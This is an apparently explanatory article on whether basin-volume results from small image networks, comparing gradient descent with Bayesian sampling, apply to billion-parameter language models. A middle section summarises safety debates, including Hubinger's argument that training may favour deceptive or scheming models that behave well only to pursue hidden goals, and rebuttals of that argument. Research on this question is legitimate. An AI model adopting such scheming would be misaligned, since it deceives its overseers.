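# Whether basin-volume results from small image networks carry over to billion-parameter language models

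## What does it mean to say that training picks networks by volume?

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why neural networks do well on data they weren't trained on. A large network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, and most of the functions that fit would give useless answers on other data, yet training tends to produce useful ones. According to the hypothesis, this is mostly because parameter settings that generalise (that is, give good answers on new data) take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that don't. The main rival explanation is that the training algorithm itself is biased toward good solutions. Chiang and colleagues named the hypothesis in 2022. Nearly all the experiments on it use small networks that classify small images, and it is an open question whether the results carry over to language models, which learn from text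 and can have billions of parameters.

### Weights, loss and functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input into an output, such as an image into a label, or a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. Parameter space is the space of all possible settings of the weights. It has one dimension per weight, so each point is one complete network.

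Training starts with random weights, each drawn from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. This is the initialisation distribution. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the direction in which it falls fastest and moving the weights a little that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Procedures of this sort are called optimizers.

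Many different parameter settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the parameter-function map, which assigns to each point in parameter space the function that the network computes there. Some functions occupy vastly more of parameter space than others, and the volume hypothesis depends on this unevenness.

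### The prior, the posterior and the optimizer

To compare training with random sampling, we first have to define what counts as one function. Mingard and colleagues define a function as the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of training and test examples, so two networks that give the same labels count as the same function, however much their weights differ.

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights implement the function f. This is also f's volume if we define the volume of a set of networks as the share of parameter space it occupies under the initialisation distribution. The distribution has to be part of the definition because ordinary volume is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, encountered this with a set of handwritten digits in which several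 pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing what the network does on the data.

Now bring in a training set S and demand zero errors on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of f among randomly drawn networks that meet the demand:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit the training data. The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is therefore P(f)/P(S) for a function that fits and zero for any other. Suppose that f and g both fit, that f has a prior probability of one in a million and g one in a billion, and that the prior probabilities of all the functions that fit add up to two in a million. Then f has a posterior probability of 0.5 and g has one of 0.0005. The function f is a thousand times as likely as g both before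 and after the training data come in, because both priors are divided by the same P(S).

Guess and check samples from this posterior by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data. This takes 1/P(S) draws on average, which is half a million in the example above. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that this average grows quickly with the number of training examples and categories, so guess and check is useful only as a theoretical comparison for all but tiny tasks.

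In practice, people train networks with an optimizer. The optimizer distribution, P_OPT(f|S), is the probability that training from a random start with a given optimizer ends at f. Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at f. This differs from the low-loss region around a solution, which is a connected set of weight settings whose loss stays below some cutoff. A large basin of attraction can lead to a small low-loss region, but the literature uses "basin" for both, which causes much confusion.

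Saying that training picks networks by volume means that P_OPT(f|S) resembles P_B(f|S). Mingard and colleagues found that the two matched closely on small image tasks and a few others.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

Researchers use "the volume hypothesis" to mean different things. For Pakman and colleagues, it is a claim about parameter space alone, that among weights with zero training error, those that also do well on new data fill a large volume. They regard this as a consequence of a more basic fact, that random weights tend to produce simple functions, and they object that "generalising well" is not even a property of the training set, since it depends on which new data one tests on. Scherlis and Belrose are more concerned with how volume affects which networks optimizers find. The hypothesis can explain why trained networks generalise only if well-generalising networks fill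 most of the volume and training favours regions with more volume.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish three claims about the optimizer. The strongest is the Bayesian version, which says that training draws its final weights from the posterior. For a loss L and a prior density ρ, the chance of ending at weights θ would be proportional to ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)), and nothing else about the training process would matter. They think this is probably false of real networks but keep it as an aid to intuition. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy relative of SGD, does sample this way in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs.

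The Bayesian version of the claim is false for plain gradient descent, even on a simple bowl-shaped loss. If a cloud of networks starts in the bowl and they all descend, then after time t the cloud's width in a direction with curvature h is exp(−ht) times its starting width. The cloud therefore shrinks exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, and its final shape doesn't match the posterior's.

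That failure is local, and the basin version is compatible with it. Under this version, the optimizer may favour some points over others within a low-loss region for reasons unrelated to volume, but the chance of ending in a given region is proportional to the region's volume.

The weak version gives up exact proportions as well. Take two kinds of network, A and B, both with low training loss, perhaps one that generalises and one that doesn't. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds between them into two terms:

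log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density of A / density of B]

Density is the probability that training ends in a set, divided by the set's volume, so it measures how much more or less often the optimizer ends there than random sampling would. The density term is zero at the start of training because no network has moved yet. The weak version is the claim that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end, at least for suitable choices of A and B. If so, volume predicts which kind of network training usually produces, but not the exact odds.

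### A loss with two minima

A network with a single weight w is enough to show how these claims differ. Suppose the programmer draws w uniformly from 0 to 10, and the loss has two minima of equal depth. Between 0 and 4, the loss is 0.1(w − 2)², a wide bowl with its bottom at w = 2. Between 4 and 10, the loss depends on d, the distance from w to 8. It is 1.6d² when d is at most 0.25 and 0.08 + 0.08d beyond that, which makes a narrow pit at the foot of a long gentle slope. The two halves meet at a ridge at w = 4, where the loss is 0.4.

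If a loss below 0.1 counts as low, guess and check accepts any w between 1 and 3 or between 7.75 and 8.25. Gradient descent with small steps moves downhill from its starting point, so the minimum it reaches depends only on which side of the ridge it starts on.

| | Wide minimum | Narrow minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss region | 1 to 3 | 7.75 to 8.25 |
| Share of low-loss volume | 80% | 20% |
| Basin of attraction | 0 to 4 | 4 to 10 |
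| Share of gradient descent runs | 40% | 60% |

The wide minimum's region holds 20% of parameter space and the narrow one's holds 5%, so volume favours the wide minimum by four to one. But gradient descent ends in the wide region in only 40% of runs and in the narrow region in 60%. The difference comes from density, the share of runs divided by the share of parameter space, which is 2 for the wide region and 12 for the narrow one. Multiplying the volume ratio of 4 by the density ratio of 2/12 gives odds of two to three for the wide minimum. All three versions of the claim, including the weak one, fail on this loss.

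If we reshape the slopes to move the ridge to w = 7, without changing the regions where loss is below 0.1, the volumes are still 80% and 20%, but 70% of the runs now end in the wide minimum. The basin version fails because it requires 80%. The weak version holds because the volume ratio of 4 outweighs the density ratio of 7/12. The Bayesian version would fail wherever the ridge was, because runs that go on long enough converge to exactly w = 2 or w = 8, whereas guess and check finds points spread evenly over both low-loss regions.

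Step size also affects which minimum a run reaches. The narrow pit has a curvature of 3.2, so gradient descent cannot settle at the bottom once the step size (the number that multiplies the slope) exceeds 2/3.2, or about 0.63. In the wide bowl, it can settle with any step size up to 10. With a step size of 8, a run that reaches w = 8.2 jumps to 3.08 on its next step, over the ridge and into the wide minimum's basin of attraction. So an optimizer can favour wide minima because they are stable at larger step sizes, and an experimenter who saw only the share of runs ending in each minimum might attribute the result to volume.

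The weak version is the one that matters for billion-parameter models. The Bayesian version fails even in a quadratic bowl. Testing the basin version would require counting how often training ends in each region over very many runs, which is infeasible for a large language model. Testing the weak version only requires comparing two kinds of network.

A large number of parameters does not guarantee that volume decides which network training finds. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. With a billion parameters, that factor has about 300 million digits. But the density term can grow in the same way. Suppose a network has N independent weights, each with the original two-minimum loss. The solution with every weight in its wide minimum has 4^N times the volume of the one with every weight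 in its narrow minimum, but only (1/6)^N times the density. Gradient descent therefore still prefers the narrow solution, by a factor of (3/2)^N, which grows with every added weight. Whether volume decides the outcome depends on how strong the optimizer's bias is per direction and how many directions it acts in.

### Why safety researchers argue about volume

Two networks can do equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards, which is why Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that standard testing cannot give enough assurance of safety. It would therefore also help to know which of these networks training tends to produce. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Mingard paper, made this case to alignment researchers in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* (2020). They worry most about a deceptive model,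 or schemer, which behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal later on. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger cites the Mingard results as evidence that training may converge on much the same solution whatever route it takes, and then argues that deception is favoured in that case. He reasons that an honest model has to encode the particular, complicated thing its trainers want, while a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal, so there are more deceptive models and they take fewer bits to specify. Hubinger accepts that deceptive models need more computation when they run, but doubts that this will stop training from favouring them. He leaves open how large the difference in bits is. Modest changes to training might overcome a difference of ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, but a difference of 10,000 bits might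 require rebuilding the whole process.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who later co-wrote the volume paper with Scherlis, criticise this style of reasoning as used in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. They parody it with a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them get other sums wrong, so counting functions would lead one to expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice it generalises, because functions are not equally likely. P(f) is meant to capture this difference. A commenter on the post accepts this but argues that the worry remains. Simpler functions have more weight settings, so counting weight settings correctly predicts generalisation, but it could still favour schemers if they are simple to specify. *Counting Arguments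 in AI Safety* (2026) also examines what one should count. A commenter there counts weight settings too, and guesses that friendly systems would be a vanishing fraction of the superintelligent ones. The post's author finds this a more reasonable starting point, but replies that most possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet evolution produced legs. That reply amounts to positing a large density term. None of these posts measures the volume of deceptive or honest models, and even a measurement would reveal little about what training produces unless the weak version holds for language models.

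## How closely did gradient descent match Bayesian sampling in small networks?

The usual evidence that gradient descent behaves like random sampling comes from a study by Mingard and colleagues, released in 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. They used networks small enough to train each one up to a million times. Gradient descent and random sampling matched closely for the few functions that training finds most often. But the match depends on several approximations, and researchers who sampled finite networks more directly got mixed results.

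### Counting the functions that training finds

To estimate how often training ends at a given function, researchers need to see the same function many times, so Mingard and colleagues used tasks with only two classes. The classes were odd and even handwritten digits in MNIST, two groups of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, positive and negative film reviews from IMDb, and two kinds of radar return in a small ionosphere dataset. The image tasks had 10,000 training examples and 100 test examples. The review task had 45,000 training examples and 50 test examples, and the ionosphere task had 301 and 50.

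The main network was fully connected, meaning that every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and about 1.9 million weights. The experiments on clothing images also used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The experiments on reviews used an LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and those on the ionosphere data used a narrower fully connected network.

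All the compared networks classify every training example correctly, so they differ only in how they label the test set. With 100 test images there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of labels, and each list counts as one function. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch (a full pass through the training set) that ended with no training errors. The experimenters then recorded the network's labels on the test set. They discarded runs that never reached zero errors, repeated the procedure between 10,000 and a million times for most settings, and took the frequency of each function as its probability under the optimizer.

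### Standing in for random draws

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 training digits is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Each output of a wide network is a sum of many small contributions from the last hidden layer, so over random draws of the weights it follows a bell curve. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix K. Each entry of K measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs vary together. The architecture and the variance of the initial weights determine K, so it can be computed without drawing any weights.

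Conditioning on the training data is then a matter of linear algebra. Write y for the training targets (−1 or 1), and use the subscripts S and E for the training and test inputs. The outputs on the test set are again Gaussian, with

mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

where I is the identity matrix and σ² sets how far the training outputs may stray from their targets (0.002 in these experiments). Drawing from this distribution and keeping only the signs gives one list of test labels, and a million draws take little time.

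This is the posterior for networks trained on squared error, and it differs slightly from guess and check. Suppose the outputs on two images each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the output on the training image is exactly 1, the output on the other image has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so it is positive 91% of the time. Guess and check requires only that the training output be positive, and then the other output is positive 80% of the time.

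For cross-entropy, the more common loss in classification, they did condition on the labels alone. That posterior has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates it with a Gaussian. The resulting relative probabilities are roughly right, but the absolute ones are often wrong. They had to multiply the probabilities by 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the reviews to make them sum to one. The cross-entropy results therefore test only whether the posterior and the optimizer give the functions similar relative probabilities. These results also cover only functions that the optimizer found, so they cannot reveal probable functions that it missed. The squared-error results are better evidence because the posterior and optimizer probabilities come from independent samples.

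### The measured agreement

On the digits, a million SGD runs and a million posterior draws had 913 functions in common. For the more probable of these, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about 10^−30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

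The overlap varied considerably between tasks. The table shows the share of posterior draws and the share of training runs that produced functions found by both methods. All results use squared error.

| Task and optimizer | Share of posterior draws | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 99.96% | 97.7% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |
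| Ionosphere, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |

The figures for the reviews come from only 2,200 training runs, so too few samples may explain much of the gap. On the ionosphere data, Adam almost always found functions that the posterior also produced, but those functions made up less than half of the posterior. With a convolutional network on the clothing data, SGD and the Gaussian process both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. This shows that they have the same most likely function, but leaves almost no other functions to compare.

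The match failed most clearly on random labels. Three quarters of SGD runs reached functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, and SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Having too few posterior samples is an unlikely explanation, because an optimizer that followed this posterior would have reached the functions found by both methods in about 99% of its runs. Mingard and colleagues attribute the failure to smaller differences in volume. When some functions have vastly more volume than others, their basins of attraction should also be larger, whatever the details of the optimizer. Random labels spread the posterior more evenly across functions, so the optimizer's own biases matter more. In terms of the weak version, the volume term shrinks until the density term can outweigh it. Text may resemble the noisy case more than the clean one, since the preceding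 words seldom determine the next word.

Less training data also weakened the match. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the runs of Adagrad, another optimizer, produced functions that also appeared in the posterior sample.

The 913 functions also provide less independent evidence than 913 separate measurements would. A few of the 100 test images were much harder than the rest, and errors on different images were close to independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images predicted the probability of a whole list of labels quite accurately. If only ten images were ever misclassified, ten error rates would determine the probabilities of 1,024 functions. Much of the agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process may arise because both tend to misclassify the same few digits.

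### Tests on Boolean functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made an earlier comparison on a much smaller problem. They trained a network of about 2,000 weights on Boolean functions, which turn seven yes-or-no values into a single yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 possible functions. Each training set contained 118 of the inputs, and because the other ten could each have either output, 1,024 functions fit it. Averaged over many training sets, how often training found a function agreed closely with that function's probability under the Gaussian process, with some scatter.

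The experimenters used Adam and a variant of SGD that keeps going back to the examples the network gets wrong, because plain SGD failed to reach zero training error. The match was good when the Gaussian process assumed a standard deviation of 10 for weights and biases (before the usual scaling by layer size), but much worse with a standard deviation of 1. This dependence on the prior makes the match weaker evidence than one found under the distribution that training starts from. In their image experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the weights of trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than the priors assumed. They suggest that SGD may favour flat solutions more than volume alone would predict.

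Mingard and colleagues also tested the same small network by random sampling, without using a Gaussian process. They drew ten billion sets of weights and kept those that labelled 32 training inputs correctly. SGD found functions with probabilities of the same order of magnitude as those in this sample, though with cross-entropy loss it found the most likely function about twice as often as random sampling did. The sample also showed that expectation propagation had put the probabilities far too low when the target function was more complex. Volume should predict SGD's results best for targets that random networks produce fairly often, and even this test had to use such targets because otherwise too few draws would have fitted the training data.

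### What the choice of optimizer changed

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer, so if two optimizers find functions at different rates on the same task, at least one of them departs from the posterior. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 digits, Mingard and colleagues measured test errors of 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam and Adagrad found much the same functions at similar rates, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed visibly from each other.

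Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate (the step size) lowered it to 2.14%. Adam with batches of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results instead. Training for another 64 epochs after the first epoch with perfect training accuracy lowered Adam's error to about 1.7% and brought its probabilities closer to the posterior's.

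They call these differences second-order. That is fair on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but the worst optimizer's test error is still 2.6 times the best one's. The ranking means little, since it comes from a single test set of 100 images and nobody tuned the optimizers separately.

### Where the approximations could mislead

Infinite width is the easiest of the assumptions to overlook. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it by drawing ten million random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 units, and recording how they labelled ten MNIST images. The frequencies matched the Gaussian process extremely well. But this tests the prior on only ten inputs, while the main experiments condition on 10,000. An error of 1% per input would compound to a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 inputs, although much of it would cancel in the ratio P(f)/P(S). More fundamentally, the kernel K doesn't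 depend on the training data, whereas a finite network can change its hidden layers to suit the task. If that change matters, the Gaussian process gives the posterior of a different model.

The neural tangent kernel is an infinite-width theory of gradient descent itself, and it assumes vanishingly small steps. On the digits, functions sampled from it covered 77.5% of the Gaussian process's probability and only 65.8% of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that the step size was the cause. The kernel theory would not have predicted the close match between SGD and the posterior.

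Two labels per input keep the number of functions manageable, since a hundred predictions on the digits can come out in only about 10^30 ways. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), a hundred predictions could come out in about 10^470 ways. A language model also assigns a probability to every token, so two models with the same top choices can still produce quite different text.

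"Fits the data" has a precise meaning when it requires zero training error. If no network can predict every training example, P(S) is zero and this form of the posterior doesn't exist. Researchers then have to choose a loss cutoff or weight networks by their loss, and the volumes depend on that choice.

A test set of 50 or 100 examples distinguishes functions only coarsely, because networks that agree on those examples could still disagree on all others. Doubling the test set would refine the comparison but roughly square the number of runs needed, so a setting that took a million runs would take about a trillion.

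### Frequent functions and rare ones

The Gaussian process can assign a probability to any list of labels, however unlikely, and those probabilities fall steeply as the number of test errors rises. Mingard and colleagues can estimate the optimizer's probabilities only by counting runs, and they acknowledge they can only conjecture that these probabilities fall in the same way.

If a function never appears in a million runs, one can be fairly confident that its probability under training is below about three in a million. If its posterior probability is 10^−20, the optimizer could favour it by a factor of 3 × 10^14 and the experiment would look the same. Agreement on the most common functions does not rule out such a bias, and in the random-label experiment SGD did reach many functions with low posterior probability.

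For a large language model, nearly every function is rare in this sense. On a test set of any appreciable size, hardly any exact list of predictions would appear twice, even in a million training runs. Researchers would have to compare broad kinds of model, as in the weak version, and the volume of each kind is the sum over all its members, including the many that would never appear in a sample.

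### Sampling finite networks directly

Sampling from the posterior of an actual network avoids the infinite-width assumption. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through parameter space so that, in the long run, the time it spends in a region is proportional to the region's posterior probability. The two main studies of this kind average the predictions of many sampled networks and measure how good the average is, rather than counting functions. Their results still bear on the volume hypothesis, because if SGD sampled from the posterior, an average over SGD runs would give the same predictions as an average over posterior samples.

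Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled with a method that amounts to SGD with momentum and added noise. They drew weights θ with probability density proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), where

U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ)

The sum runs over the training examples, and p(θ) is the prior density. A temperature T of 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures give "cold" posteriors, which in effect count every training example 1/T times and sharpen the prior by raising it to the power 1/T. For a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Predictions improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and were still better than SGD's at 0.0001. For a network that classified IMDb reviews, the best temperatures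 were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

They looked hard for a flaw in the sampling, but the sampler passed their accuracy checks. Low temperatures performed best at every batch size they tried, and T = 1 still did worse when they extrapolated to infinitely many samples. They suspected the prior, because a random draw from it tended to put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance did not fix the problem. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell further below 1 as the networks got deeper and wider, which weakens the case that the match improves with size.

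The two studies condition on the data in different ways, so this result doesn't flatly contradict the Gaussian-process result. Mingard and colleagues liken requiring zero errors to using a low-temperature version of cross-entropy, so their posterior may be closer to a cold posterior than to the posterior at T = 1.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, disputed the finding itself. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as a particle moving over the posterior landscape, computes every gradient from the full training set, and accepts or rejects each move to correct for simulation errors. On CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, spread over 512 specialised chips, and produced 720 sampled networks. In these samples, the posterior at T = 1 did better than SGD. They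 also reran the earlier team's code without data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image), and the advantage of low temperatures disappeared.

Augmentation cannot fully explain the effect, because the earlier review classifier did not use it. The two teams also gave that classifier priors with different variances, 1 and 1/40. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that augmentation, a poor prior, and curation (keeping only examples with clear labels) can each produce the effect alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) still described the conditions for the effect as hard to identify, and noted that priors built from data seem to reduce it in smaller models and increase it in larger ones.

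Izmailov and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between SGD and the posterior of a finite network. They measured how often each method's top predicted class matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images degraded by varying types and amounts of corruption.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the posterior | Accuracy, degraded images | Agreement, degraded images |
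|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

The top row gives the agreement between one sampling chain and the other two, which is roughly the best score one could expect. A single SGD network is a poor comparison because it is one draw set against an average of hundreds. The average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer comparison, and on ordinary images it comes within 2.5 percentage points of the top-row score. This result from finite networks roughly supports Mingard and colleagues. On degraded images the gap widens to nearly seven points, and the SGD average is six points more accurate. Gradient descent and posterior sampling can therefore agree closely on familiar data but differ on unfamiliar data. All the function counts used test examples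 from the same source as the training data, so they would not have revealed this difference.

Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is not guaranteed to find the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that the networks' predictions mixed well, but separate chains settled in different parts of parameter space and some weights never mixed. They also used a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, which differs from the distribution used to initialize training.

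### Assumptions behind the match

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it fails | Situation in large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | The calculated posterior belongs to a different model | Width is finite and hidden layers adapt to the data |
| Two labels per input | Matching labels hide different probabilities | Tens of thousands of possible tokens |
| Zero training error | The posterior depends on a loss cutoff or a temperature | Training loss stays above zero |
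| Coarse functions | Networks that match on the test set differ elsewhere | Inputs are open-ended |
| Frequent functions are typical of the rest | Optimizer bias toward rare functions goes unseen | Almost every exact function is rare |
| Volume differences dwarf optimizer bias | The density term decides the outcome | Unknown, and noisy text may shrink the differences |
| The prior matches the starting weights | The volumes are the wrong ones | Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights |
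| Test data resemble training data | Agreement breaks down on unfamiliar inputs | Users supply inputs unlike the training text |

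## Do randomly sampled networks generalise as well, and how does that change with data and size?

Another way to test the volume hypothesis is to randomly sample networks that fit the training data and measure how well they do on new data. If volume explains why trained networks generalise, the random ones should do about as well. With a few dozen training images, they do much worse than networks trained by gradient descent. The difference in accuracy usually narrows as the training set grows, but the ratio between their error rates doesn't always fall. Results conflict on the effect of making the networks wider.

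### Guess and check on a handful of images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) applied guess and check to a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The main tasks used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. A network of this size can fit so few images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so a perfect fit does not guarantee good test results. Yet the sampled networks did much better than linear classifiers, and about as well as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss.

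All the networks had zero training error, but some classified the training images by a wider margin and so had a lower loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared SGD with guess and check within each bin. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks found by guess and check have relatively high losses.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. This suggests that networks can generalise without gradients, but as they note, it doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a starting network step by step, so there is no reason to expect them to find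 solutions in proportion to volume.

### How the starting weights produced a tie

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the choice of starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. They produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all fitting the same 16 MNIST images (eight 0s and eight 7s), and tested them on 2,008 others. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that makes the starting weights smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, so it made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

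Starting weights as large as 1 give LeNet very large outputs. Once such a network classifies all 16 images correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero, so training practically stops at the first solution it reaches. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because LeNet's hidden units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten therefore multiplies the outputs by ten without changing any predicted label.

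Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check. These already fitted all 16 images, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So SGD goes on lowering the loss after a network fits the training images, and ends at a kind of network that generalises better but is less common among those that fit. If "low loss" means zero training error, the density term is substantial in this experiment.

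A defender of the volume hypothesis could reply that zero training error is too loose a cutoff, and that random networks might generalise as well as SGD's if their losses were as low. Chiang and colleagues address this by grouping networks into bins by loss, but the bins depend on how one measures loss. Raw loss is unsuitable because scaling up the weights of a network that already fits its training data lowers the loss without changing the labels it predicts. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' weight norms (a measure of the overall size of the weights). Peleg and Hein instead divide by the fastest rate at which the output changes as the image changes, so the loss reflects how far the images lie from the boundary between the classes. As networks found by guess and check get wider, their accuracy at a given loss rises under Chiang and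 colleagues' correction but falls under Peleg and Hein's.

Under either correction, well-initialised SGD reaches much lower losses than guess and check, which leaves few networks to compare at equal loss. Peleg and Hein found some overlap by stopping SGD after one epoch, when its losses were similar to those of guess and check. At equal loss, the SGD networks still had better test accuracy. This is evidence against the reply, but it doesn't show how well random networks with much lower losses would generalise.

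### Width and depth when data are scarce

Peleg and Hein then varied LeNet's width, from 269 weights to 43,746 in the MNIST version. Even the narrowest network could fit any labelling of the small training sets, which had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose with width for SGD but hardly changed for guess and check, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest networks on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network would fit the training images also hardly changed. The same pattern appeared in a five-layer fully connected network, a small residual network (a convolutional network whose connections can skip layers) and a further test with 128 images of 0s and 7s.

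Widening these networks therefore seems to leave the balance of volume between good and bad solutions about the same, while SGD gets better at finding the good ones. In wider networks, it found solutions with larger margins. The narrowest network also has good solutions. When Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, it generalised well, and those weights would also have fitted a smaller subset of the images, but SGD doesn't find them when it trains on only that subset.

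In LeNets with 198 to 4,753 weights, by contrast, adding layers always made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Because both methods responded in much the same way, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. Deep networks do very well with plenty of data, so they don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that randomly sampled deep networks would also do well with plenty of data, but testing this by guess and check would take too much computation.

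### Measuring volumes too small to sample

Random guessing would label all 600 images in a ten-class training set correctly about once in 10^600 attempts. Random networks produce less haphazard labels, but sampling them until one gets every image right is still impractical. Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a system's particles that have a given energy, because a random arrangement almost never has one of the rarer energies. In 2001, Fugao Wang and David Landau published an algorithm that steers a random walk so that it visits every energy about equally often, then works out the number of arrangements at each energy from how much steering was needed.

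Pakman and colleagues applied the Wang-Landau algorithm to networks in which each weight is either −1 or 1. With N weights there are 2^N possible networks, so measuring volume just means counting networks. They sorted networks into bins by the number of training images and test images that each labels correctly. The algorithm keeps a running estimate, g, of the number of networks in each bin:

1. Set g to 1 for every bin, and choose an adjustment factor f, initially about 2.72.
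2. Flip a few weights at random, and find the bin that the changed network belongs in.
3. Move to the changed network with probability g(current bin)/g(new bin), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply g for the bin where the walk now stands by f, and count one visit to it.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the bins, reset the visit counts, replace f with its square root, and carry on. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

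Suppose one bin holds 900 networks and another holds 100, and each proposal picks one of the 1,000 at random. A walk that accepted every proposal would spend 90% of its time in the larger bin. Each visit to a bin raises that bin's g and makes the walk less likely to return. Once the larger bin's g is nine times the other's, the walk accepts only one in nine proposals to enter the larger bin and divides its time equally between the two. The ratio of the two g estimates then equals the ratio of the two volumes.

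This method reaches networks that guess and check would never find, but it takes a lot of computation because every step requires testing the changed network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. Pakman and colleagues divided the bins into overlapping ranges, ran a separate walk for each range on its own graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours (nearly four weeks), with almost a billion steps per walk.

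### Typical networks that beat SGD

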